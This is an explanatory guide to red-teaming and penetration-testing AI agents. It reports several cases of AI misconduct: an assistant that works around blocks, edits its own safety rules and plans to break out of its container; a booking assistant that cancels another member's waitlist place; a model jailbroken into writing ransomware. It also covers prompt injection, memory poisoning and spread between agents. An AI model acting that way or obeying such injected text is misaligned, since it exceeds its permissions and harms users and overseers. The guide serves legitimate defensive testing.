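GPT-Red's results are also some evidence against the view that people find more attacks than programs do. On a replica of a public competition held after the one by Nasr and colleagues, it succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, while people had succeeded in only a small share. But Anthropic has written that human researchers consistently find more creative attacks than automated systems do. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use, so the shop's tester can't use it. The tester can still have an ordinary language model write variants overnight, then spend the morning on the few that nearly worked.

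### What two public competitions found

The largest public test of this kind took place from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against agents running on 22 models, for $171,800 in prizes. Gray Swan ran the competition, and its sponsors included the UK institute and several AI companies. The 44 scenarios had simulated tools and explicit rules. In one, the agent was a medical clerk that had access to 100 patients' records but was allowed to look up only the current user's. The attacker had to get another patient's record, which closely resembles the furniture shop's problem.

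An automated judge decided whether each attack had succeeded, and participants could appeal to human experts. More than 62,000 attacks succeeded, and every model broke its rules at least once for each target behaviour.

The success rate depends on how it is calculated. Dividing successes by all attempts gives about 3.4%. Zou and colleagues divided by user sessions instead and reported an average of 12.7%. Measured by behaviour, the rate was 100%, because every behaviour was produced at least once. A buyer who sees only one of these numbers could easily misjudge the risk.

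Indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. The difference was larger for forbidden actions, at 36.8% compared with 4.2%. A vendor who tests the support agent only through the staff chat window would therefore probably report a much too low attack success rate.

Zou and colleagues made a benchmark from 4,700 of the successful attacks. A single query made models break the rules in 20 to 60% of behaviours, depending on the model. After ten queries, the figure was close to 100% for most models. This set was also fixed, but it was very effective because its attacks had just worked on current models. Such a set quickly becomes less useful. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, Anthropic has since replaced the benchmark because its Claude models were close to the best possible score.

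A later Gray Swan competition shows that the origin of the attacks matters as well as their age. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and usually had to leave no sign of it in the final answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

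The researchers tried successful attacks on other models. Those that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81% of the time on each of the other models, while those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, never worked on Opus 4.5. A tester who collected attacks from weak models would therefore have given Opus 4.5 a perfect score, even though participants had broken it in 13 of 37 scenarios. CAISI's own account, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, also stresses this asymmetry and the need for tests that change with the attackers.

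Successful attacks often failed when the researchers reran them on the same model, though at least half worked a second time on the Claude and GPT models. An attack added to a collection because it worked once may have succeeded by chance, so the shop's tester needs to test the chosen wording in new runs.

Large collections of attacks can also contain many copies of one idea. After removing exact duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues still found 63 nearly identical attacks that told the agent it was in a simulation with a control panel, and together these worked in 21 scenarios. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a larger set may be the same attack repeated. Testers should therefore count different methods separately from different wordings.

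The competition was in some ways easier for attackers than practice is, because participants saw the whole conversation before the injection and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They did not test attacks over several turns, although a customer can easily write to the shop again after the first reply.

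Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) suggests how much that could matter. The network company Cisco attacked 15 models directly, without an agent around them. The attacks' success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from the low single digits with one prompt to nearly 25% when the attacker could continue the conversation. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did better over several turns than with one prompt, so the ranking of the models changed too. The shop's tester should include at least one exchange of several emails.

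### Injection rates in 2026

Published rates have fallen considerably since the CAISI tests, at least for the best models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from Claude Opus 5's July system card, the report on tests and risks that a developer publishes with a model. According to TechFeed, Anthropic developed the benchmark with Gray Swan, the UK institute and CAISI, and it uses 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios.

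| Model | Success on one attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | not quoted | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | not quoted | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | not quoted | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | not quoted | 20.0% |

The differences are large enough to matter when the shop chooses a model. But Anthropic helped design the test and published the results, and the test uses a fixed set of attacks.

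OpenAI's own figures for GPT-5.6 Sol look much better. Help Net Security reports that the model scored above 97% on several indirect-injection benchmarks and failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. The 97% and Anthropic's 20% do not necessarily conflict, because a model that resists an attack 98.5% of the time has a 20% chance of failing at least once in 15 tries. Buyers should ask how many attempts the attacker had before they compare two developers' percentages.

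*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October figures for a newer model at second hand. The model scored 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. If every hostile email had the remaining 2.87% chance of working, an attacker would need to send about 24 for an even chance of success. The attacker would probably need more, because repetition helps less when the chances vary. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes it as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is weak evidence about how the model handles a stranger's email, because in a jailbreak the attacker is normally the user.

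Attack success rates also depend on what the agent is doing. According to VentureBeat, the February system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports no successes in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6% without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them. Another VentureBeat article reports that an adaptive attack tool succeeded against the later Opus 4.8 in 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, or 2.09% with safeguards. The coding tests may have differed, so these results do not show that the newer model is weaker.

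The best recent result is for browser agents. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. Even if new scenarios are just like those tested, that result is consistent with an attack success rate of up to 2.3%. Rehberger's attack on Claude Code is another reason to be cautious about calling the problem solved.

The furniture shop can use the published rates to choose a model, but it needs its own tests to find out how often an email or a delivery instruction hijacks the finished agent. Those tests will give a rate only for the attacks that one tester thought of in two weeks. Testing a limit in the database function directly gives a firmer result, because the result does not depend on how persuasive the email was.

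## Privilege escalation and persistence: an assistant taken to root, and planted memories

After a first successful attack, NIST and PTES both have the tester try to gain higher privileges and explore what else the new access can reach. PTES also calls for a way back in that survives a reboot, where possible. Both standards call for removing the tester's tools and files at the end.

Someone who hijacks an agent usually has no account on its machine but has some influence over a program that does. Testers report that this influence can be enough to take over the machine and can continue after the conversation ends.

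### A consumer assistant taken to root

*When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* describes a test of a consumer assistant for everyday personal and business tasks. ZwillGen, a US law firm that sells such tests, published it on 16 July 2026, and Mondaq republished it. The testers had only the chat window that every user gets. Through it they obtained lasting root access (full administrator's rights) to the environment in which the agent ran.

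They needed no exploit to get started, because the agent was designed to run operating-system commands on request. When it lacked administrator rights or an outside connection, it looked for another way and presented each attempt as help with the user's problem. Its developers had told it to be resourceful and to act without asking.

The safety rules existed only as instructions in ordinary text files that the agent's own account could edit. After the testers deleted the rules, the agent became more willing to help plan attacks. It scanned its surroundings and wrote a plan for breaking further into its own environment, which the testers did not carry out. The testers also collected passwords, access tokens and private keys.

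The account claims somewhat more than its details support. The testers had root in the agent's private container, an isolated compartment on a larger machine, but had only planned to get out of it. The introduction says they turned the agent into a tool for attacking other users, but the details describe only an email with a hidden injection, written to hijack a second agent. They don't say whether any second agent followed it. The text also switches between "one agent" and "one recent engagement", so some details may come from other products.

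The product is unnamed, and no independent check is known. ZwillGen rewrote its page on 28 August and removed the root compromise without giving a reason. The case is therefore weak evidence of how common such failures are.

SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* reports a similar claim about another product. Rein Security says it ran its own code on the backend of a retailer's assistant through the shopper interface. It reported the flaws to the retailer on 13 March 2026 and said they were still open on 16 July.

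Whatever happened in ZwillGen's test, a tester can easily check for writable rules by logging in with the agent's account and trying to edit every file that shapes its behaviour.

ZwillGen's revised page adds a useful test in which the tester gives the agent a goal without specifying the whole route, blocks the obvious route, and watches whether the agent asks, stops or works around the block. In the page's example of a workaround, an Australian gym member asked an assistant to book a class, and the assistant cancelled another member's place on the waiting list, which moved its own user up by one. No attacker was involved. This test depends on the stop conditions in the scope because the tester doesn't know what the agent will try.

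### The confused deputy

In these cases a trusted program uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. The problem predates language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented time on shared computers. According to UT Austin's lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, a compiler, which translates source code, also maintained a billing file that users could not write to. The compiler let users choose a file for its debugging output, and a user who chose the billing file caused the compiler to overwrite it. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write there, but not on whose behalf it was writing.

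*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* defines the agent's version in symbols. Let *R* be the set of permitted pairs, each consisting of a user or program and a resource it may access. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) calls an agent a confused deputy if it accesses a resource for a user when

(user, resource) ∉ *R* but (agent, resource) ∈ *R*.

For example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks the agent for everyone's salary, and the agent fetches the list with its own account.

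This definition doesn't cover every hijacking. The furniture shop's employee who asks the support agent to clear the queue may well have permission to read every customer's record. Her pair is then in *R*, so the condition isn't met even if the agent follows instructions in a stranger's email. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) covers this case with a broader definition, in which injected content makes an agent use legitimate authority for the attacker's goal. A tester should therefore check whether the user had permission to make each tool call and whose text led to it.

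*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three differences between agents and the compiler in Hardy's case. An agent's decision depends on its prompt and partly on chance. Its authority comes through a chain of people, programs and services. The hostile request arrives inside a document or email rather than as an explicit command. A programmer could have fixed Hardy's compiler by making it open the debugging file with the user's rights. The last difference makes that fix harder to apply to an agent, because the surrounding program must identify whose request the agent is carrying out, and a context that mixes six people's text doesn't show that.

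The damage depends on the permissions the tools run with. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) warns about permissions that are broader than the task requires or that outlast it, and the shop's database account has both problems.

### Text that outlasts the session

In memory poisoning, an attacker gets the agent to store text that it reads again in a later session, when the email or web page the text came from is no longer there.

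Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated how to plant memories in an agent built with Amazon Bedrock Agents, a commercial service for building agents. The team made a travel assistant that could book trips, read web pages and keep a separate memory for each user. When a session ends, the service uses a model to summarise it, then adds the summary to the agent's system instructions for the next session.

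In the demonstration, the victim gave the assistant a link to the attacker's page. The page contained hidden text written for the summary step, so the assistant's answer looked normal. The summary included the attacker's instructions under an invented heading. When the victim returned several days later to book a trip, those instructions had the same authority as the developer's own. The assistant made the booking and also sent the details to the attacker's server. Developers can set the service to keep such summaries for up to 365 days.

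A tester who had read only the first answer would have recorded a failure. The summary doesn't exist until the session closes or times out, so the tester has to end the session before checking the memory.

Unit 42 left Amazon's prompt-attack filter off and reported no success rate. Amazon replied that the filter gives effective protection. Unit 42 agrees that Amazon's built-in protections can stop this attack, but its parent company sells a similar filter. Neither reports trying an attack rewritten to get past the filter. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defences they tested by adapting their attacks to each one.

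*ZombieAgent*, from another security vendor, Radware, describes a comparable result on ChatGPT. Instructions from a single shared file entered the assistant's memory and kept working in new chats. Radware reported the flaw on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it 81 days later, on 16 December.

Some companies already use a mild form of memory poisoning as advertising. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts meant to influence an assistant's memory. Many were instructions to remember a company as a trusted source. The prompts came from 31 real businesses, including a security vendor. Websites typically hid them behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Microsoft counted attempts and said that their effect varied between assistants and over time, so the figures don't show how many memories changed.

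### How often planted memories work

The best-known controlled study is *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025). In its attack, MINJA, the attacker is an ordinary user who can only send requests and read the answers. The agent stores past requests with the reasoning it used, and for each new request it retrieves the three to five most similar records as examples. The attack depends on all users sharing this memory.

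The attacker's requests lead the agent to store false reasoning about a chosen subject. In a test using medical data, a record might state that patient A's data is now under patient B. When someone later asks about patient A's prescription, the agent retrieves that record as an example and looks up patient B instead.

Dong and colleagues tested agents for health records, online shopping and general questions. In most experiments they mixed 15 attack requests with 50 honest ones and then asked 30 new questions about the victim subject. On average, 98.2% of attack requests produced a malicious record, and the agents answered 76.8% of the later questions with the attacker's reasoning. The second rate ranged from 57% for swapped patients to 98.9% for one version of the shopping agent. Because this rate was measured after all the attack requests, it isn't comparable with the chance that one hostile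 email works.

Honest use sometimes made the attack less successful. In a further test with swapped patients, the success rate fell from 68.9% with 25 honest requests to 31.1% with 100. It stayed above 80% for medication records and the shopping agent.

Records left in memory by an earlier attack also lowered the success rate of the next one, from 50% to 30% in one test and from 86.7% to 70% in another. A tester who doesn't restore the memory between attacks may therefore underestimate the later ones.

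Planted records were hard to detect. Dong and colleagues found that malicious and honest records were too similar for a filter based on text embeddings to separate. They also had GPT-4o screen the requests. A screening prompt written for the medical attacks caught 131 of 135 malicious requests about patients, but none of the 135 sent to the shopping agent. A general prompt caught 53 of the 135 shopping requests, but it also flagged 34 of 50 honest requests about patients.

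*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) points out that MINJA's results came from idealised conditions. Its own tests on health-record agents varied the starting memory and the number of records retrieved. It also tried defences that score how far to trust each entry. These could block every entry when the threshold was strict, and they missed subtle attacks when it was loose.

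### Newer attacks and defences

Later work in 2026 dealt more with indirect poisoning, where the attacker never talks to the agent. The planted text must get through summarising and filtering into memory, be retrieved later, and then change what the agent does. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (September 2026) optimises the text for all three steps together. The attack still scored between 41% and 66% on the study's own measure of success under the defences tested.

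*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the rate at which a stored instruction takes effect differs from the success rate of the whole attack. If 60% of hostile emails plant a note in the agent's memory and half of those notes later change its behaviour, the attack works 30% of the time.

One common defence checks each note before the agent stores it. In tests reported in *MemPoison* (2026), such checks were much less effective against attacks subtler than a plainly corrupt entry, such as those where the harm lay in a combination of entries or appeared only in a certain context. A filter that reads one note at a time is unlikely to catch harm that depends on several. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) reports that there are few dedicated defences and that most of the literature covers MINJA-type attacks and AgentPoison, which assumes direct access to the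 memory.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) argues that neither a note's content nor its history can establish whether an agent may act on it, because an attacker can launder the text. The agent may summarise it in its own words, a trusted tool may repeat it, or several planted sources may appear to confirm each other. The proposed defence binds each note to its origin when it is written, and gives an untrusted note authority only through corroboration that an attacker cannot fake with many false sources. On a benchmark with eight models, laundered attacks succeeded up to 68% of the time against existing defences and never against this one. The same researchers built the defence and the benchmark, so an outside attacker still needs to test the zero success rate, as was the case for Claude Code.

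According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), agents do better on long tasks when they store and retrieve notes freely, but this also gives attackers more opportunities.

### Movement from one agent to another

On a network, testers use the first machine's connections and stored passwords to reach other machines. Agents also pass tasks to each other in ordinary language, and an injection can travel with the task.

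*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives an example in which a user asks a coordinating agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains an attacker's request for a payment. The coordinator passes the request to a finance agent but leaves out that the user had authorised only reading. The finance agent has valid credentials, so the payment service accepts the order. Every login in this chain is genuine, and the service cannot detect that the order originated in the attacker's email.

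The receiving agent often cannot check either. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes how a high-privilege agent may accept a forged message from a compromised low-privilege one. *Delegation Without Trust* requires that the owner can cryptographically trace the authority at each handover to a person who granted it. A tester can check this by picking a completed payment and asking the owner's staff to find that person.

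An attack can spread between agents through shared storage, without any messages between them. Unit 42 found a risk in the access rights that the starter toolkit for AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running agents, creates automatically. According to SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’*, these rights let any agent in a company's Amazon account read and poison every other agent's memory. Amazon responded that nobody should use the automatic rights in a production system. A conventional cloud tester could find this fault by reading the permissions, without writing any prompts.

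The older terms therefore have fairly close counterparts.

| Network test | Agent test | Proof the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| User and administrator rights | Tools, and the accounts behind them | A tool call that the requester could not have made directly |
| Lateral movement | Messages, shared memory or stolen tokens that reach another agent | Another agent in the scope acts on the planted request |
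| Backdoor program or extra account | Stored note, poisoned summary or edited instruction file | An effect in a new session, without the original text |
| Backdoor that survives a reboot | Note that survives the end of the session and later summaries | The same effect after each of these events |
| Password on the backdoor | None | The note can do only something harmless |

The last row matters for safety because PTES requires authentication on any backdoor, so that a real intruder can't use it, but a planted note has no password and may affect any session that retrieves it. The tester should therefore write a note that concerns only an invented customer and asks for nothing more harmful than an odd phrase in a reply.

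A planted memory is less dependable than a backdoor because it works only if the agent retrieves and follows it. Testers therefore have to measure persistence over many sessions.

### Cleaning up

PTES's clean-up list covers scripts, temporary files, backdoors, added accounts and changed settings. The tester gives the client a list of all changes and clearly marks any that the tester could not reverse. This works when testers make the changes themselves. But an agent may save notes that nobody asked for, and a log of the testers' actions would not show them, so the team needs a copy of the agent's state from before the test.

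| Save before the test | Restore afterwards | Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Memory notes and session summaries | Reload the saved copy | Export the memory and compare every entry |
| Policy documents and search index | Remove test documents and rebuild the index | Compare the document lists and search for the test phrases |
| System prompt, safety rules and summary template | Reload the saved files | Compare checksums, short codes that change if a file changes |
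| Tool list, descriptions and permissions | Reload the settings and remove test tools | Call a forbidden function and confirm that the program refuses |
| List of accounts, keys and tokens | Delete test accounts and replace every exposed key | Try the old keys |
| Mail queue and scheduled tasks | Cancel whatever the test created | Compare the queue with the saved list |

The model reads tool descriptions to choose a tool, and *LLM agents security duality* cites research in which attackers steered that choice by planting text in them. These descriptions are easy to overlook because they look like documentation. An agent can copy a key into its context, and from there the key may reach the logs and the model provider, but PTES's clean-up list does not include replacing keys.

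Deleting the planted note is often not enough. Amazon's default summary template gives the model its earlier summaries, so a planted sentence may reappear in a later one. A search for the tester's exact words can miss it if the model rephrased it. Comparing the whole memory with the saved copy will show the new entry however the model worded it.

The saved copy may already contain an attack. If an employee clicked one of the buttons that Microsoft found, restoring the copy would bring the advertisement back. Someone should therefore read the notes before the test starts. If the notes show signs of an earlier intrusion, under PTES the testers save their own logs, hash them so that later changes can be detected, and give them to the client.

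Logs need different treatment from notes. PTES forbids testers to clear logs without specific authorisation, because the client may need them as evidence. But some agents, such as those in the MINJA study, use their records of past requests as memory, so keeping those records leaves the attack in the agent's memory. The contract can allow testers to export a sealed copy and then delete the entries from the agent's store.

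Finally, the tester repeats the sessions in which the note used to work. Suppose the note changed the reply in 24 of 30 sessions before the clean-up. If it were still there and still worked 80% of the time, the chance of five sessions with no effect would be 0.2^5, or about 0.03%. For a note that worked only once in 30 sessions, five clean sessions would be almost no evidence that it was gone, so the tester has to rely on the comparison of the stored data for proof.

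### The support agent after a first success

The furniture shop's agent has four tools and no command line, so it has no obvious path to root like the one in the July assessment. The tester should still check which files the agent's account can edit. The agent cannot change its system prompt, but it can in effect write instructions for itself by saving notes, which the program adds to the context ahead of the employee's request.

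Working on the copy, the tester sends an email as one of the invented customers. In it, the tester asks the agent to remember that replies about a certain order, which belongs to a second invented customer, should end with "Greetings from the warehouse". The tester then ends the session, opens a new one and uses the employee account to ask for a reply about that order.

Suppose 18 of 30 emails leave a note in the assistant's memory, and the phrase appears in 12 of the 18 sessions that follow. The stored note works 67% of the time, and the whole attack works 40% of the time (12 of 30). The report should give both rates, because the shop can fix how the assistant saves notes separately from how it uses them.

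The tester then checks whether a note can widen the agent's access, for example with an instruction to attach the second customer's invented address to replies to the first. If the database function returns only the sender's own records, the note should have no effect, even when the agent tries to follow it.

Fixed fields would be a better memory than free text for this shop. The agent could store a preferred delivery day under a customer's number, and the program would load it only for that customer. A field that accepts only the name of a weekday can't hold an instruction. The shop would lose some useful notes, such as a warning that the sofa has to go in through the garden.

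Lateral movement can apply even when the system has only one agent, because an employee may have a separate assistant that reads the shared mailbox. The tester can set up a copy of that assistant behind the same gateway and check whether it acts on text in the support agent's replies. The test excludes suppliers' and customers' assistants.

To clean up the copy, the testers export the evidence, and the shop then deletes the copy and its keys. The short session on the live agent needs more care, because restoring its memory from an old backup would erase real customers' notes saved since then. The shop should switch off the save function for that session, export the notes before and after it, and delete the invented customer's record by hand.

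## Reporting: an automated assessment of Llama Scout measured against the standards

A client uses a penetration tester's report to decide what to repair, and another tester may have to use it a year later to repeat the attacks. Software can now produce much of the material for such a report automatically. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) describe a testing agent from their security company, Dreadnode, that attacked Meta's language model Llama Scout 674 times in about three hours. The agent kept detailed records, but its 85% success rate is hard to interpret, and the target was a model without tools.

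### What the standards expect

According to PTES's *Reporting*, the testers use the executive summary to tell managers why the test took place, how serious the overall risk is, what caused the main problems and in what order to fix them. The technical report covers scope, methods, each attack with its evidence, the access gained and the remedy. If the objectives changed during the test, the testers must list the changes in the summary and include the signed amendment in the appendix.

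PTES also expects testers to report their failures. They should list the machines they could not exploit, give the ratio of successes to failures for phishing, and name the defences that worked. For an agent, the report should also say how many times the testers tried each attack that failed.

For each risk, the testers look for the root cause of the flaw, which PTES states is never a missing patch. At the furniture shop, the root cause is that the shop gave the support agent an account that can read every customer's record, and the wording of the hostile email is only a symptom.

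NIST SP 800-115 recommends logging the time of each test action, the tester's name, the testing and target machines, the tool and the command, so that the system's owner can tell the testers' actions from a real intruder's. It also warns against confirming an automated finding with a second automated tool, because both may raise the same false alarm. Checking by hand is slower but usually more accurate. The finished report needs encryption because a thief could use it to plan an attack.

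### How the agent tested Llama Scout

An operator typed the objectives in ordinary language, and the agent chose the attacks, wrote the scripts and ran them. An attacking model rewrote its prompts based on their scores, as in the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues. In this assessment, a judge model scored each prompt from 0 to 1 by how fully Llama Scout's answer met the harmful goal.

The agent used three methods. Tree of Attacks with Pruning develops several prompts in parallel and drops the weak ones. Graph of Attacks with Pruning refines prompts in a graph instead of a tree. Crescendo starts with harmless questions and escalates over several turns. The agent combined these with five prompt treatments: a false claim that the model is in a special educational mode, role play, translation, Base64 encoding (which turns text into a string of letters and digits), and no change.

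The 68 goals covered harmful content and bias. Llama Scout's outputs included a ransomware program, a phishing email from an imaginary bank and a job advertisement in gendered language.

| Expected in a report | What Dheekonda and colleagues provide | What a client would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One model and 68 goals | The application, data and tools around the model |
| Method | Three attack methods, five prompt treatments, and the names of the attacking and judging models | A list of the combinations that the agent ran, since 674 attacks cover at most two-thirds of the 1,020 possible ones |
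| Evidence | The prompt, the answer and a full trace for each finding | The judge's error rate |
| Severity | A level that depends on the judge's score and the type of goal | An estimate of the loss |
| Remedy | Successful prompts that a developer could use for further safety training | A specific repair and a retest |
| Managers' summary | A dashboard of success rates and critical findings | The consequences for the business |

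### What the 85% counts

Dheekonda and colleagues report 573 findings from 674 attacks, a rate of 85%. But their results also list 401 full jailbreaks, 20 partial ones and 253 refusals, so only 59.5% of the attacks produced a full jailbreak.

The severity figures probably explain the difference. The findings rated medium or higher add up to 421, the same as the number of full and partial jailbreaks. The other 152 findings are rated low, the rating given for scores of at least 0.3. The 85% seems to include 152 attacks that are classed as refusals in the same results. Without them, the success rate would be 62.5%.

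The rates for the three methods must be based on yet another counting rule. Crescendo and Graph of Attacks each have a success rate of 100%, and Tree of Attacks has 96%, so the overall rate could not be 85% if all of these figures measured the same thing. The rates for individual methods may be the share of goals that the agent reached at least once, rather than the share of single attacks that succeeded.

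One model, kimi-k2-instruct, was both attacker and judge. This is a weakness because the attacker keeps whatever raises the judge's score, including text the judge overrates. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes and may, for example, score an answer filled with safety warnings as a full jailbreak. A person can correct a finding in Dreadnode's software, which then recalculates the totals, but the published totals do not separate findings a person confirmed from those only the judge scored.

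Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* explains the choice of model by noting that models with strong safety training sometimes refuse to write attacks, even for a legitimate test. The article calls the model "Kimi 2.5", which does not match the name in the paper, so a reader trying to repeat the test from the article could easily pick the wrong model.

Speed is the best-supported result, though the three hours cover a limited set of attacks and goals. Dheekonda and colleagues say a full assessment takes days. They have not compared the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that skilled people are still better at new exploit chains and at social engineering that depends on context.

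### Publishing without notice to Meta

The paper reproduces harmful answers word for word, including malicious code. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that he had not coordinated disclosure with Meta before publication. He said he intended the work mainly for awareness and research demonstration. He had not checked whether later versions of Llama Scout resist the same attacks.

His defence is that the attack techniques were already public. This is a good reason to discuss the techniques but a weaker reason to print the answers. Meta could not have repaired copies of the model that people had already downloaded, but with some notice it could have checked the findings and warned the companies that use the model.

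The contract for the furniture shop's test should name the person who reports a working injection to the model provider's security contact, and set a date for that report. The testers can put the working attack text in a separate encrypted annex, so the managers' copy explains the risk without including a usable exploit.

### What a report on an agent must add

Llama Scout could only write text in this assessment, so the ransomware it produced encrypted no files. The judge scored whether the answer fitted the request, not whether the program ran. Dreadnode's software also has attacks for agents, such as poisoned tool descriptions, but the case study used none of them.

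A tester who reads only an agent's answer can report an action that never happened or miss one that did. *GreyZone* (2026) points out that an answer that appears to comply doesn't prove that the action took place, and that the answer may not mention effects elsewhere in the environment. The support agent might write "I have sent the orders" after the mail server rejected the message, or it might send them and reply only with a polite note about a late delivery.

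The tester at the furniture shop could add six entries to the usual report. The numbers are invented.

| Entry | What the tester writes for the support agent |
|---|---|
| Model and prompt version | The provider's exact model identifier, the dates of the test, the sampling settings, and checksums of the system prompt, tool descriptions and memory |
| Tool permissions | The four functions, the account behind each one, and the limits that the code enforces |
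| Number of tries | The chosen email worked in 60 of 299 runs, each from the same saved memory |
| Judge error | A program looked for the orders in the tester's mailbox, and a person checked 50 of its decisions without finding a mistake |
| Full action log | Every context, tool call, tool result, saved note and outgoing message, with times |
| Harm reached | Fifty invented orders arrived in the tester's mailbox, and the same database query could have fetched the entire customer table |

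The action log extends the log that Scarfone and colleagues describe. The testers' log may show only the command that sent the email, while the agent's log shows the query and the message that followed. Both logs need the same test number so that a reader can connect them. The agent's log may contain customers' details and access keys, so the contract should set a date for deleting it.

Judge error matters most when the attack success rate is low. Let *p* be the true success rate, *s* the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The judge will report a rate of

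*q* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*, so *p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

If the judge reports a 10% success rate, recognises 90% of real successes and wrongly counts 5% of failures as successes, the true rate is about 5.9%. The reported rate is then about 70% too high, even though the judge is usually right. A tester can estimate *s* and *f* by having a person label a random sample of runs. NeuralTrust lists recall (*s*) and the false-positive rate (*f*) among the metrics in OWASP's manual. At the furniture shop, it is simpler to check the mailbox, because a program can recognise an invented order by its number.

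### Severity under CVSS

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores a flaw from 0 to 10. In version 4.0, the tester records how an attacker reaches the system, how complex the attack is, what conditions and privileges it requires, and whether a user has to take part. The tester then rates the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, first for the vulnerable system and then for any systems beyond it. The separate rating is useful for agents because a hijacked agent can damage the systems it is connected to.

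CVSS has no field for a measured success rate. Attack complexity is either low or high, so a malicious email that works 20% of the time can get the same score as one that works 1% of the time. The base score also doesn't reflect whether the agent keeps a memory or acts without approval.

The tester could score the hijacked support agent as follows. The attacker works over the internet and needs no account. Attack complexity is high because the email has to get past the mail filter and the model's training. An employee has to ask the agent to clear the queue, which the tester counts as active participation. Loss of confidentiality is high because the attacker can read every customer's record, and loss of integrity is high because he can decide what the shop tells its customers. The system remains available. The tester treats the mailbox and database as part of the system, so there is no loss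 to other systems.

OWASP uses the same values in a worked example about a deepfake and gives it a CVSS score of 7.4, which is high. Another tester could reasonably disagree with some of these choices, as Microsoft and NIST did over EchoLeak, so the report should include the values as well as the score.

### What AIVSS adds

OWASP developed the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) to account for what an agent can do with a flaw. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced the latest version, 0.8, on 19 March. It starts from the CVSS 4.0 score and adds part of the distance to 10:

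AIVSS = [CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × (*F* / 10) × *T*] × *M*

*F* is the sum of ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. *T* is 1 if attackers already use the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or a detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. *M* is 1 for weak or missing safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong, tested ones.

For the support agent, the ten factors might look like this.

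| Factor | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | It sends mail without anyone's approval |
| Tools | 0.5 | It has only four functions, though one can read every record |
| Language | 1 | Ordinary text determines which tool runs |
| Context | 0.5 | It acts on mail, orders and policy documents only |
| Non-determinism | 1 | The same email can succeed or fail, and the guardrails are weak |
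| Opacity | 0.5 | The logs show tool calls but not which text caused them |
| Persistence | 1 | Its notes last from one session to the next |
| Changing identity | 0 | It always uses the same accounts |
| Other agents | 0 | It works alone |
| Self-modification | 0 | It cannot change its prompt or tools |

The sum is 5.5. The tester has a working exploit, so *T* is 0.97, and the existing safeguards failed, so *M* is 1. The score therefore rises by 2.6 × 0.55 × 0.97, or about 1.4, from 7.4 to 8.8. Both scores are in the high band, which runs from 7.0 to 8.9.

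A second tester who scored tools and opacity at 1 would get 9.0, which is critical. OWASP advises readers to compare severity bands rather than decimals and not to average scores, but this doesn't help when two half-point choices move a finding into another band.

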